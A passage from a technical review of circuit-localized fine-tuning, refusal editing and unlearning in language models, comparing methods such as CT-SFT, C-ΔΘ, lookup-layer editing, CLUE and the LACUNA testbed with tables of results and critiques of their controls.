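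The first version of the paper, *Mechanisms are Transferable*, made the stronger claim that CT-SFT consistently beat full fine-tuning. With 100 Acehnese examples, training 18 circuit heads gave 54.7% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 42.8%. The revision calls the circuit "highly competitive among sparse methods" and reports a higher average for full fine-tuning. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the first used a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and smaller circuits. But in the first version's Acehnese example, training the 18 heads with scores nearest zero reached 53.7%, so nearly all of the advantage over full fine-tuning came from training few heads, regardless of which ones.

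### Why heads outside the circuit can learn the task

A knockout score measures what a component contributes now. A gradient measures how the output would change if the component's weights changed. These can be very different. Suppose the score for the correct label is

s = w₁a + w₂b

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and that a = 0.5 and b = 2 on a Javanese sentence. The second component contributes nothing, so disabling it has no effect and a circuit search would leave it out. But raising w₁ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, while raising w₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2. The component outside the circuit is the faster one to train.

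In a real model, a head outside the sentiment circuit might already attend to the right Javanese words but pass on nothing that affects the label. A little training could make it add information about those words to the residual stream, where the frozen Indonesian circuit can use it. Learning a task by repurposing components outside its circuit is called capacity recruitment. It could also explain why training the random heads preserved Indonesian slightly better, since that training left the original circuit's weights almost unchanged.

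Nur'aini and colleagues found the same pattern on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They located a circuit using English examples, then trained on other languages. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, training the three sets of non-circuit heads gave an average accuracy of 64.5% in the new languages and 73.3% in English, compared with 63.5% and 72.0% for training the circuit.

Another possible explanation is that the random heads include backups that the search missed. Their knockout score of 14% in the 1B model shows that some of them already contributed to the task. In the 3B model, knocking out the random heads had almost no effect, yet they still learned as well as the circuit, which fits recruitment better. But knocking out a backup can also have no effect while the main components work, so this result doesn't rule out backups. Repeating the circuit search after training would show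 whether new heads had taken over part of the task.

Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that CT-SFT can adapt an ability the model already has but can't create one. Their Llama model was only 47% accurate on XNLI in English, where guessing gives 33%, and no method brought it above that level in the new languages.

### Adding refusals through a weight difference

The language experiments add to an existing skill. C-ΔΘ strengthens a behaviour that the model shows too rarely, the refusal of harmful requests in a given category, and tries to avoid refusing harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues tested it on crime, hate, sexual content, and unqualified health and legal advice. The method

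1. takes a harmful prompt and runs the model on it twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer;
2. uses EAP-IG to score how much each MLP output unit contributes to the difference in the model's next-token predictions;
3. makes a mask of the top 15% or 20% of units;
4. trains two copies of the model under this mask, one to refuse the harmful prompts and one to comply with them;
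5. subtracts the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model.

(The revised paper ranks the units of all layers together, instead of keeping the same share in each layer as the first version did.) Writing θ₀ for the original weights and θ⁺ and θ⁻ for the refusing and complying copies, the edited model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The subtraction cancels changes unrelated to refusing. If a weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.56 in the refusing copy and 0.52 in the complying copy, the shared increase of 0.02 drops out. The difference is 0.04, so with α = 1.5 the final weight is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.56. Kasliwal and colleagues choose α for each model and category to maximize refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice.

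The main comparison is with ordinary weight steering, which applies the same subtraction to the same MLP matrices without a circuit mask. A further control trains the lowest-ranked units instead of the highest-ranked. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model and category | Before | No circuit mask | Circuit mask | Lowest-ranked units |
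|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 |
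| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 | 27.2 / 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

The circuit mask helped most with crime prompts on Llama, where it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4% to 2.6% and only slightly reduced refusals of harmful ones. On sexual content, it did worse than ordinary weight steering, because the model refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts and the same share of harmful ones. The gap was larger in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 12.8% of harmless sexual prompts with the mask and 5.2% with ordinary steering, though the mask raised refusals of harmful ones by four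 points. But in Gemma-3-12B, the mask raised refusals of harmful sexual prompts from 65.8% to 84.0% and halved refusals of harmless ones.

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the overall advantage to choosing the right units, but none of the ablations they list uses a random mask. Ordinary weight steering trains all the units and C-ΔΘ trains at most a fifth of them, so the methods differ in how many weights they train as well as which ones. Training any fifth of the units might reduce refusals of harmless prompts too.

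The control with the lowest-ranked units keeps the number of units fixed. Averaged over the categories, refusal of harmful prompts was about 20 points higher with the circuit mask than with this control on Llama, but under 4 points higher on Gemma. The control also used the α chosen for the circuit mask. On Llama, it left refusals of harmless prompts close to their original level, so a larger α might have closed some of the gap. All of these results come from a single random seed.

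The edits did little damage to most other abilities of the two models in the table. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, stayed within 1.5 points of the original, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, within 2.5. The largest loss was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Llama's score fell from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content. These comparisons are with the unedited model, so they don't show whether the mask preserved the abilities.

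The edits are less specific to a category than the separate masks suggest. On Llama, the masks for two categories had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for two random masks of that size. Training on crime prompts also raised the refusal rate on a separate set of legal prompts from 65% to 100%. A developer who wants a model to refuse only one kind of harmful request would need a more precise method.

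### Strengthening the correct steps in mathematical reasoning

Most circuit searches use tasks that the model answers with a single token, but a solution to a maths problem can be hundreds of tokens long. Prakash and colleagues therefore first look for the token at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collect a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, one generated by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and the other by sampling.

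The simplest choice is the first token on which the two solutions differ, but the difference may just be a comma versus a full stop. A better method, called branching, feeds the sampled solution back to the model one token at a time and, after each token, completes the solution by greedy decoding. The pivotal token is the one that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. In one problem about a school class, the model had written "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing with "the" led to the correct answer, while "no" led to a wrong one.

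The next step is to find components that favour the right token. With the weights frozen, the method gives each component a mask value m between 0 and 1 and multiplies its output by 1 + m, so that m = 1 doubles it. Gradient descent then chooses the mask values that minimise

−(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

If λ is 0.01, a component is worth including when doubling its output widens the gap between the two tokens by more than about 0.01. This search selects components that would help if they were stronger, which is closer to the purpose of training than selecting those that break the behaviour when disabled. It still tests only changes in strength, whereas training can also change what a component's output contains.

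Finally, the method trains the selected components for up to 50 steps to widen the same gap. Prakash and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school maths problems into templates and varies their names and numbers. Training and test problems come from the same templates, so the results don't show whether the models got better at new kinds of problem. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points for the branching method. Results for the first two kinds of training are averages over three seeds.

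| Model | Accuracy before | Selected components | All components | LoRA | Share of components selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 | 0.25% |

The mask made no consistent difference to the gains. Finding the right token mattered more, since branching beat the simpler method in all four models. Under the simpler method, Gemma-2-2B gained only 2.9 points with the mask but 9.1 without it.

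The last column also makes the edits look smaller than they are. It counts a neuron and a head's whole query matrix as one component each, although the matrix has hundreds of times as many weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the selected 0.17% of components included on average 337 of the model's 672 query matrices, and in Gemma-2-2B the selection included 180 of 208. The selected components contain roughly 7% of either model's weights, more than the share that CT-SFT trains.

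With branching, other abilities hardly suffered, with or without the mask. With the mask, MMLU scores changed by less than a point, TriviaQA (general knowledge) scores by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, and TruthfulQA scores by at most 0.3. Without it, no score fell by more than 0.6 points. The mask clearly prevented forgetting in only one case, the simpler token method on Gemma-2-9B. Both runs gained about four points in maths, but the TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it.

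### Better learning and less forgetting

Advocates of circuit training claim that the located components learn the task better and that freezing the rest prevents forgetting. A method can provide one of these benefits without the other. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, for example, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B answered this question correctly in English but with "Toronto" in Italian. They traced such errors to attention heads that pass on the wrong information, and trained the 40 most important of these heads on 2,000 Japanese examples.

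Full fine-tuning improved performance in Japanese by 12.4 points, compared with 10.3 for training only the 40 heads. But it made English 10.7 points worse, while training the 40 heads improved it by 4.4. Averaged over eight languages, training the 40 heads gained 3.3 points and full fine-tuning lost 0.2. Training the 100 heads that the search ranked least important gained 2.2 points, about two-thirds as much as training the 40 heads.

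The studies differ in which alternatives they trained for comparison.

| Method | Unrestricted training | Low-ranked components | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-SFT | yes | yes | yes, from outside the circuit |
| C-ΔΘ | within the same matrices | yes | no |
| Constructive Circuit Amplification | yes | no | no |
| Sun and colleagues' head training | yes | yes, but 100 heads against 40 | no |

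Only the CT-SFT experiments can separate the effect of training these particular components from the effect of training few components. In those experiments, choosing the circuit made little difference to learning or to the retention of Indonesian, but modestly helped emotion classification.

The evidence that restricted training forgets less than full fine-tuning looks much stronger, but it depends on how well the researchers ran the full fine-tuning. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning cut the English MMLU score from 74.7% to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Nur'aini and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and say they didn't tune each method separately. Prakash and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and used validation problems to decide when to stop, and their unrestricted training on branching tokens caused almost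 no forgetting. As with fact editing, part of the apparent advantage of a located edit may come from comparing it with poorly run fine-tuning.

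## Unlearning confined to where a fact is looked up

Freezing most of a model may limit side effects, but removing knowledge also requires training the part that holds it. Guo and colleagues argue that common localization methods, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, select the wrong part. These methods score components by their effect on the model's output, so they tend to select the components that read a fact out. Training those components hides the fact, while training the earlier MLP layers that look it up removes it.

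### Looking up a fact and reading it out

The argument builds on Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Geva and colleagues (2023), whose account of factual recall resembles the one behind ROME. In their account, MLPs in fairly early layers add an athlete's sport to the residual stream (lookup), and later attention heads and MLPs turn it into a prediction (extraction).

A toy model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the score for "basketball" is

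score = r × u

where u is the amount of "basketball" information that the lookup layers add for a particular athlete, and r is how strongly a later head reads it. If six lookup layers each supply a sixth of u, disabling one of them lowers the score by a sixth, while disabling the head lowers it to zero. A method that ranks components by their effect on the output will put the head first.

Training r down to zero stops the model from answering "basketball", but u is still there. If another head reads u when the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the model still gives the old answer in that format. The edit is also easy to undo, because the head with strength r serves every athlete. Retraining the model on a few athletes can restore r, which also restores the answers for all the others. By contrast, each athlete has a separate u, so restoring it for one need not restore it for another.

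### How the lookup layers are found

Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, after each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the model's activations. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but Guo and colleagues left them out because earlier work had attributed the lookup mainly to MLPs and the heads might have other functions.

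Probes of this kind don't work for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories. For this dataset, the researchers used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. They

1. patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the output, and took the components with large effects on the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits as the extraction mechanism;
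2. patched the paths from MLPs to that mechanism, and selected the MLPs that changed the logit gap by more than 0.02.

The second step still measures an effect on the output, but only the part of that effect that passes through the extraction mechanism. The two kinds of localization are therefore more similar for CounterFact than their names suggest.

### Training and controls

The training objective for an edit is a weighted sum of the losses on the new answers, the other facts in the dataset and general text:

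L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_SFT

To unlearn a sport without teaching the model a replacement, Guo and colleagues swapped the first term for a loss based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. This loss flattens out once p is small. Plain gradient ascent would keep pushing p down, from 0.01 to 0.0001 and beyond, which can damage other abilities.

Guo and colleagues compared the lookup MLPs with components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, and with randomly chosen components or MLPs, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. Two other baselines trained every MLP or the whole model. The random controls were at a disadvantage because they reused learning rates tuned for lookup, causal tracing and whole-model training, although Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended strongly on which components they trained.

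### What multiple-choice questions reveal

Nearly all the methods did well on prompts worded like the training examples, but their results differed when the researchers asked for the same facts in a multiple-choice format. The table shows accuracy after the model was trained to forget which athletes play basketball, so lower numbers are better in the two basketball columns.

| Components trained | Basketball, original wording | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
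|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching looks perfect in the first column, but the model still picked basketball in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs brought this down to 11%. Training the whole model did nearly as well, at 20%, so the table is stronger evidence against output-based localization than for restricting the training. The 11% suggests that the model had learned to avoid the answer and may still have the knowledge, because a model that had merely lost it would pick basketball about a quarter of the time when choosing from four sports.

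Lookup localization had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a new sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. In multiple-choice questions, the lookup-edited models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with causal tracing or without localization. They also did better than both random controls, which is the best evidence that these particular MLPs matter. On CounterFact, lookup editing again did best on multiple-choice questions. It also did best on paraphrases, except when the researchers edited 64 facts in four successive groups of 16, where editing random components worked better.

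But when the edit reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally, and editing only where the fact is looked up had just a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. One general rule, such as replacing "basketball" with "golf", could satisfy that edit without changing what the model stores about each athlete.

### Do the edits reach the stored knowledge?

Guo and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge by training probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited, then applying the probes to the edited athletes. The probes recovered the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers after output-based edits. They recovered it least after lookup edits, which also made the new sport detectable at an earlier layer than the other edits did.

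This is partly a consequence of how the test works. An edit in layer 20 cannot change the activations in layer 10, so a probe at layer 10 will still find the old answer. The comparison with whole-model training is more informative, because that training could have changed the early layers too. In Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, it left more of the old answer in those layers than lookup editing did. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as lookup editing.

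In the other test, which measured relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers returned after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. This fits the toy model, in which repairing a shared head brings back the answers for athletes who weren't in the retraining data.

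However, the random controls, all-MLP training and whole-model training were competitive with lookup editing on this test. Selecting components by their output effect made an edit easy to reverse, but avoiding that problem didn't require finding the lookup layers. The test also didn't distinguish the methods on the other tasks. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers came back under any method. When every player of one sport had been changed to golf, all the answers came back, because half the players are enough to show the pattern for the rest.

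The researchers also tried soft prompts, which are strings of trained vectors added to the prompt to draw out the old answers. These mostly recovered little, whichever components had been edited. But in Gemma-2-9B they recovered over 60% of the athletes' original sports after output-based edits, and under 40% after lookup, all-MLP or whole-model training.

Guo and colleagues' explanation for the poor results of output-based methods is less secure than the results themselves. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching did select mostly extraction components, covering 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. But causal tracing covered slightly more of the lookup MLPs' weights (36%) than of the extraction MLPs' (30%). In a further experiment, instead of training the weights, the researchers learned which ones to set to zero. With causal tracing, this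 removed similar shares of the weights in the extraction MLPs (0.15%) and the lookup MLPs (0.13%).

These findings qualify Hase and colleagues' result that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work, because another kind of localization can still help. But the edits covered at most 64 facts at a time, and finding the lookup layers required manual analysis of each dataset. Editing early layers may also harm a model's general abilities. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports significant harm from doing so in Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, where causal tracing at the last subject token often peaks in the earliest layers, so it edits middle layers instead. Guo and colleagues saw no such harm on MMLU, so the risk may depend on the editing method.

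### Components that both kinds of knowledge need

Even the right lookup layer contains other facts. *SIMU* (2025) searched a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model for neurons critical to the knowledge to be forgotten. It found 1,768 that were critical only to the forget set and 14,968 that were also critical to the retain set, whose examples were very similar to those in the forget set. Excluding the shared neurons from training would protect the retained knowledge but might leave much of the unwanted knowledge in place.

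An earlier method scored every weight by its effect on both. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, asked how the forget loss would respond to a small change in one weight if the model also had to keep its retain loss low. Their approximate answer is

score = w × g_f − (1/γ) × g_r × g_f

where w is the weight, g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight, and γ is a constant. The method trains the weights with the largest scores in absolute value. On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth, which multiplies the second term by a million. Unless g_r is minuscule, the ranking then favours weights with large gradients for both losses, so the mask contains many shared weights.

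On TOFU, WAGLE made the model forget slightly more than whole-model training did with each of three forget losses, but a random mask came within four percentage points of WAGLE each time. The choice of mask had a larger effect on retained abilities under the most aggressive loss, where the average score was 62% with WAGLE, 56% with whole-model training and 42% with a random mask. With the other two losses, the random mask scored less than two points below WAGLE.

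WAGLE trains all the selected weights with the same objective. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the components needed only for the unwanted knowledge from those also needed for retained abilities. It finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, using noising and denoising together so that the circuits include backup components. It then translates both circuits into logical formulas in which "true" means keeping a node and "false" means changing it. A solver looks for an assignment that disables the forget circuit and preserves the retain circuit.

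Suppose that the circuits are

forget = A OR B, retain = B AND C

Disabling the forget circuit requires changing both A and B, since either could produce the unwanted answer alone. Preserving the retain circuit requires keeping both B and C. So A is a forget node, C is a retain node, and B is a conflict node, because no assignment satisfies both demands. If the circuits were instead

forget = A AND B, retain = A OR B

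there would be no conflict. Changing either node disables the forget circuit, and the other is enough for the retained ability.

Each input to a sum (an ADDER gate) contributes only part of the result, so CLUE handles these gates by convention. It treats them as OR in the forget circuit, where every contribution must be removed, and as AND in the retain circuit, where every contribution must be kept.

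Training then has two stages. The first trains the forget nodes for one epoch, using only the forget loss. The second trains the conflict nodes for five epochs with both losses, and everything else stays frozen. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar three-way division to language models that recommend products, with a separate update rule for each group.

CLUE's main tests include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The table shows results for making Zephyr-7B forget the WMDP cybersecurity questions while retaining SST-2, a sentiment task.

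| Method | Parameters changed | Cybersecurity questions answered wrongly | Sentiment accuracy | Average on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 44.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Whole-model training | 100% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 73.3% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE did best in all three tests and changed the fewest parameters, though still more than half the model. Training the conflict nodes separately was important. When Chen and colleagues let the second stage change every weight, sentiment accuracy fell by 26 points.

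The last column shows a more serious problem. The model lost over a third of its average score on unrelated tasks, and its MMLU accuracy ended at 24%, about the same as guessing among four options. The same model scored 58% before unlearning in Jia and colleagues' tests. A model that can no longer answer ordinary multiple-choice questions will also fail the hazardous ones, so the result doesn't show that CLUE removed the hazardous knowledge specifically. MMLU accuracy was higher with other retained tasks, at 37% to 41%. The forget loss may have contributed to the damage, since it trains the model to give refusal-style answers. Jia and colleagues avoided that loss on WMDP because forcing refusals on its plain texts made models forget unrelated knowledge too.

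CLUE also includes no comparison with a random mask of equal size and no relearning test, so it is unclear whether the solver's choice of nodes matters or whether the knowledge could return.

Before unlearning, the solver classed 3.7% of nodes as forget nodes and 44.2% as conflict nodes, where the two circuits overlapped. A new search afterwards found 8.6% and 28.0%. Chen and colleagues take the change as a sign that training separated the circuits, but it also means that a mask computed beforehand was partly out of date by the end, and they list the fixed circuit as a limitation. This may matter less for facts than for skills, since they later found in *Navigating by Old Maps* that MLP circuits stay fairly stable during fine-tuning while attention circuits move.

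### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Conflict nodes suggest that unlearning does more harm when forgotten and retained knowledge overlap. But comparing different datasets or algorithms can't establish this, because they also differ in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the dataset and algorithm fixed and varied the model.

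One experiment trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the English Wikipedia. It reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. Under its training scheme, biology articles could update only these components, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with these components switched off. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The six models used this scheme for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The more steps used the scheme, the further apart the model's internal representations of biology and other subjects were.

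Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about the reserved components. They compared the damage to other knowledge when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology text and lowers it on other text | about 4 times |
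| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | about 1.3 times |
| RMU | Disrupts internal activations on biology text and preserves them on other text | about 4 times |

The direction was the same for all three, though the error ranges overlapped for weight divergence regularisation. For RMU, the damage was tiny in every model, and the model with 20% special training did about as well as the least entangled ones. The researchers also measured damage to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the unlearning methods did not protect. The first two methods again did more damage to more entangled models, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

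Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of entanglement. Their training scheme also concentrates biology knowledge in a few components, so the models may differ both in where they store that knowledge and in how much it overlaps with other knowledge. Either difference could make the knowledge easier to remove. Separating the two effects would require models that store the knowledge in equally few components but with different amounts of overlap.

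## Tests in which the storage location is known in advance

When an edit to located components fails, the search may have identified the wrong components, or knowing the right ones may not help the edit succeed. Experiments on ordinary models can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows where such a model stores a given piece of data.

Boglioni and colleagues point out that it is circular to use the weights selected by an attribution method as a substitute for a known location and score other methods against them. If one method selects neurons 1 to 100 and another selects neurons 51 to 150, the overlap measures only how far they agree, and both could be wrong. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's parameters as well as its outputs, but it also identifies the relevant parameters after training.

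To know the storage location in advance, an experimenter can choose some of the model's weights, freeze the rest, and train the model on data it has never seen. Whatever the model learns must then come from changes to the chosen weights.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built the first benchmark of this kind in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a small random set of value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. Value vectors are the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream when active. They then measured how many of the trained vectors each of five localization methods recovered. In a second test, on text the models had memorised during their original training, they disabled the located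 neurons and checked whether the models could still produce the text.

Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, and all five could find the right neurons to some extent. Disabling the 0.5% of neurons that the best method located in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But the located neurons also helped the model recall other memorised passages, so none of the methods isolated neurons specific to a single passage. The benchmark measures only localization, not whether a correct location improves unlearning.

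### Unlearning in the true region and in a random one

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this question using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about invented authors. The models had to forget 10% of the questions. The researchers first used existing localization methods, each of which selected 10% of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and trained only those vectors to forget.

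Unlearning methods differ in how much they reduce general ability, so comparing them at one arbitrary point can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps, producing a series of models that had forgotten progressively more. They plotted forgetting against retention across the series and measured the area under the curve, with a larger area being better. They also recorded how much each method had made the model forget when general utility had dropped to 95% of its starting value.

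Random value vectors did best on both measures in both models. On Llama, the area was 0.529 for random vectors, 0.525 for WAGLE, 0.522 for a method based on activations, and 0.491 for MemFlex, which selects weights where the gradients for forgetting and retaining differ. WAGLE originally scored single weights, so selecting whole vectors may have disadvantaged it. But when Lee and colleagues reproduced its original procedure, it still did slightly worse than a random selection (0.532 against 0.536).

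These methods might simply have failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues

1. fine-tuned a model on the retain set, using all its weights;
2. chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by training only those;
3. made the model unlearn the forget set, training either the same vectors or a random 10% from outside them.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. The table shows the average area under the curve.

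| Unlearning method | How it works | Llama, true region | Llama, random region | OLMo2, true region | OLMo2, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Lowers the probability of the forget answers, most strongly for confident tokens | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | Makes the forget answers less likely than in a reference model | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | Favours "I don't know" over the forget answers | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
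| RMU | Disrupts internal activations on forget text | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the true region scored higher in nine of 16 comparisons and the random region in seven. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. A further test with invented personal records gave the same result. Some scores varied a good deal between seeds, so five seeds could miss a moderate benefit. But the tests showed no sign of the large advantage that localized unlearning assumes.

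The unlearning methods may have made poor use of the information about location, since they specify only what the model should output. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each MLP's output to match its output in the model from step 1, which had not been trained on the forget set. The random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one.

The structure of an MLP makes this less surprising. Its output is a sum of value vectors v, each multiplied by its neuron's activation m:

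output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

In a simplified example where the value vectors are single numbers, a model stores a fact by raising v₁ by 1. If a question about the fact gives m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0.5, lowering v₂ by 2 exactly restores the old output. But v₁ still contains the fact, and a prompt that activates only the first neuron would retrieve it. An edit in the wrong place can therefore succeed on the test questions without erasing the fact. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether the answers would return, so their experiment can't show whether editing the true region makes forgetting more durable.

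They also caution that their result may not carry over to knowledge that a model learned with all its weights free to change. They tested only MLPs, not attention.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues' testbed, LACUNA, fixes the storage location down to individual weights and includes a test for knowledge that comes back. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the last two layers. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of profiles and general text. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text updated all the weights.

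Neither model memorised the profiles usefully with 1% or 2%, so 5% was close to the minimum. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed little.

Three groups supply the data to forget, and three supply the data to retain. For each type of detail, the testbed has 100 memorised profiles to forget and 100 to retain. The data to forget and the data to retain always concern different types of detail, because some unlearning methods did poorly when both were, for example, email addresses. This makes the task easier than many real requests, which might ask a developer to remove one person's email address and keep everyone else's.

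To measure localization precision, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a score for how much unlearning changed it and compare the scores with the true mask:

AUC = P(a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it)

Suppose unlearning changes two weights inside the mask by 0.03 and 0.01, and two outside it by 0.02 and 0. The inside weight changes more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC would be 1 if every inside weight changed more than every outside weight, and 0.5 if the size of the changes were unrelated to the mask. The researchers also tried scores that measure whether unlearning reversed the change made during injection, and reported whichever score favoured each method most.

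The tests covered AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. SimNPO is a leading gradient-based method that makes the forget answers less likely, and its updates weaken as the model forgets them. For comparison, the tests included an oracle, which is given the true forget mask and changes only the weights inside it. Its simple objective raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that the models still predicted correctly when the task was to forget email addresses.

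| Method | 1B, forget | 1B, retain | 1B, AUC | 7B, forget | 7B, retain | 7B, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.911 |

SimNPO removed most of the target answers from the smaller model and kept all the answers it was meant to retain, but its changes fell inside the mask barely more often than chance. Its AUC was at most 0.516 across all four types of detail and both models. SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

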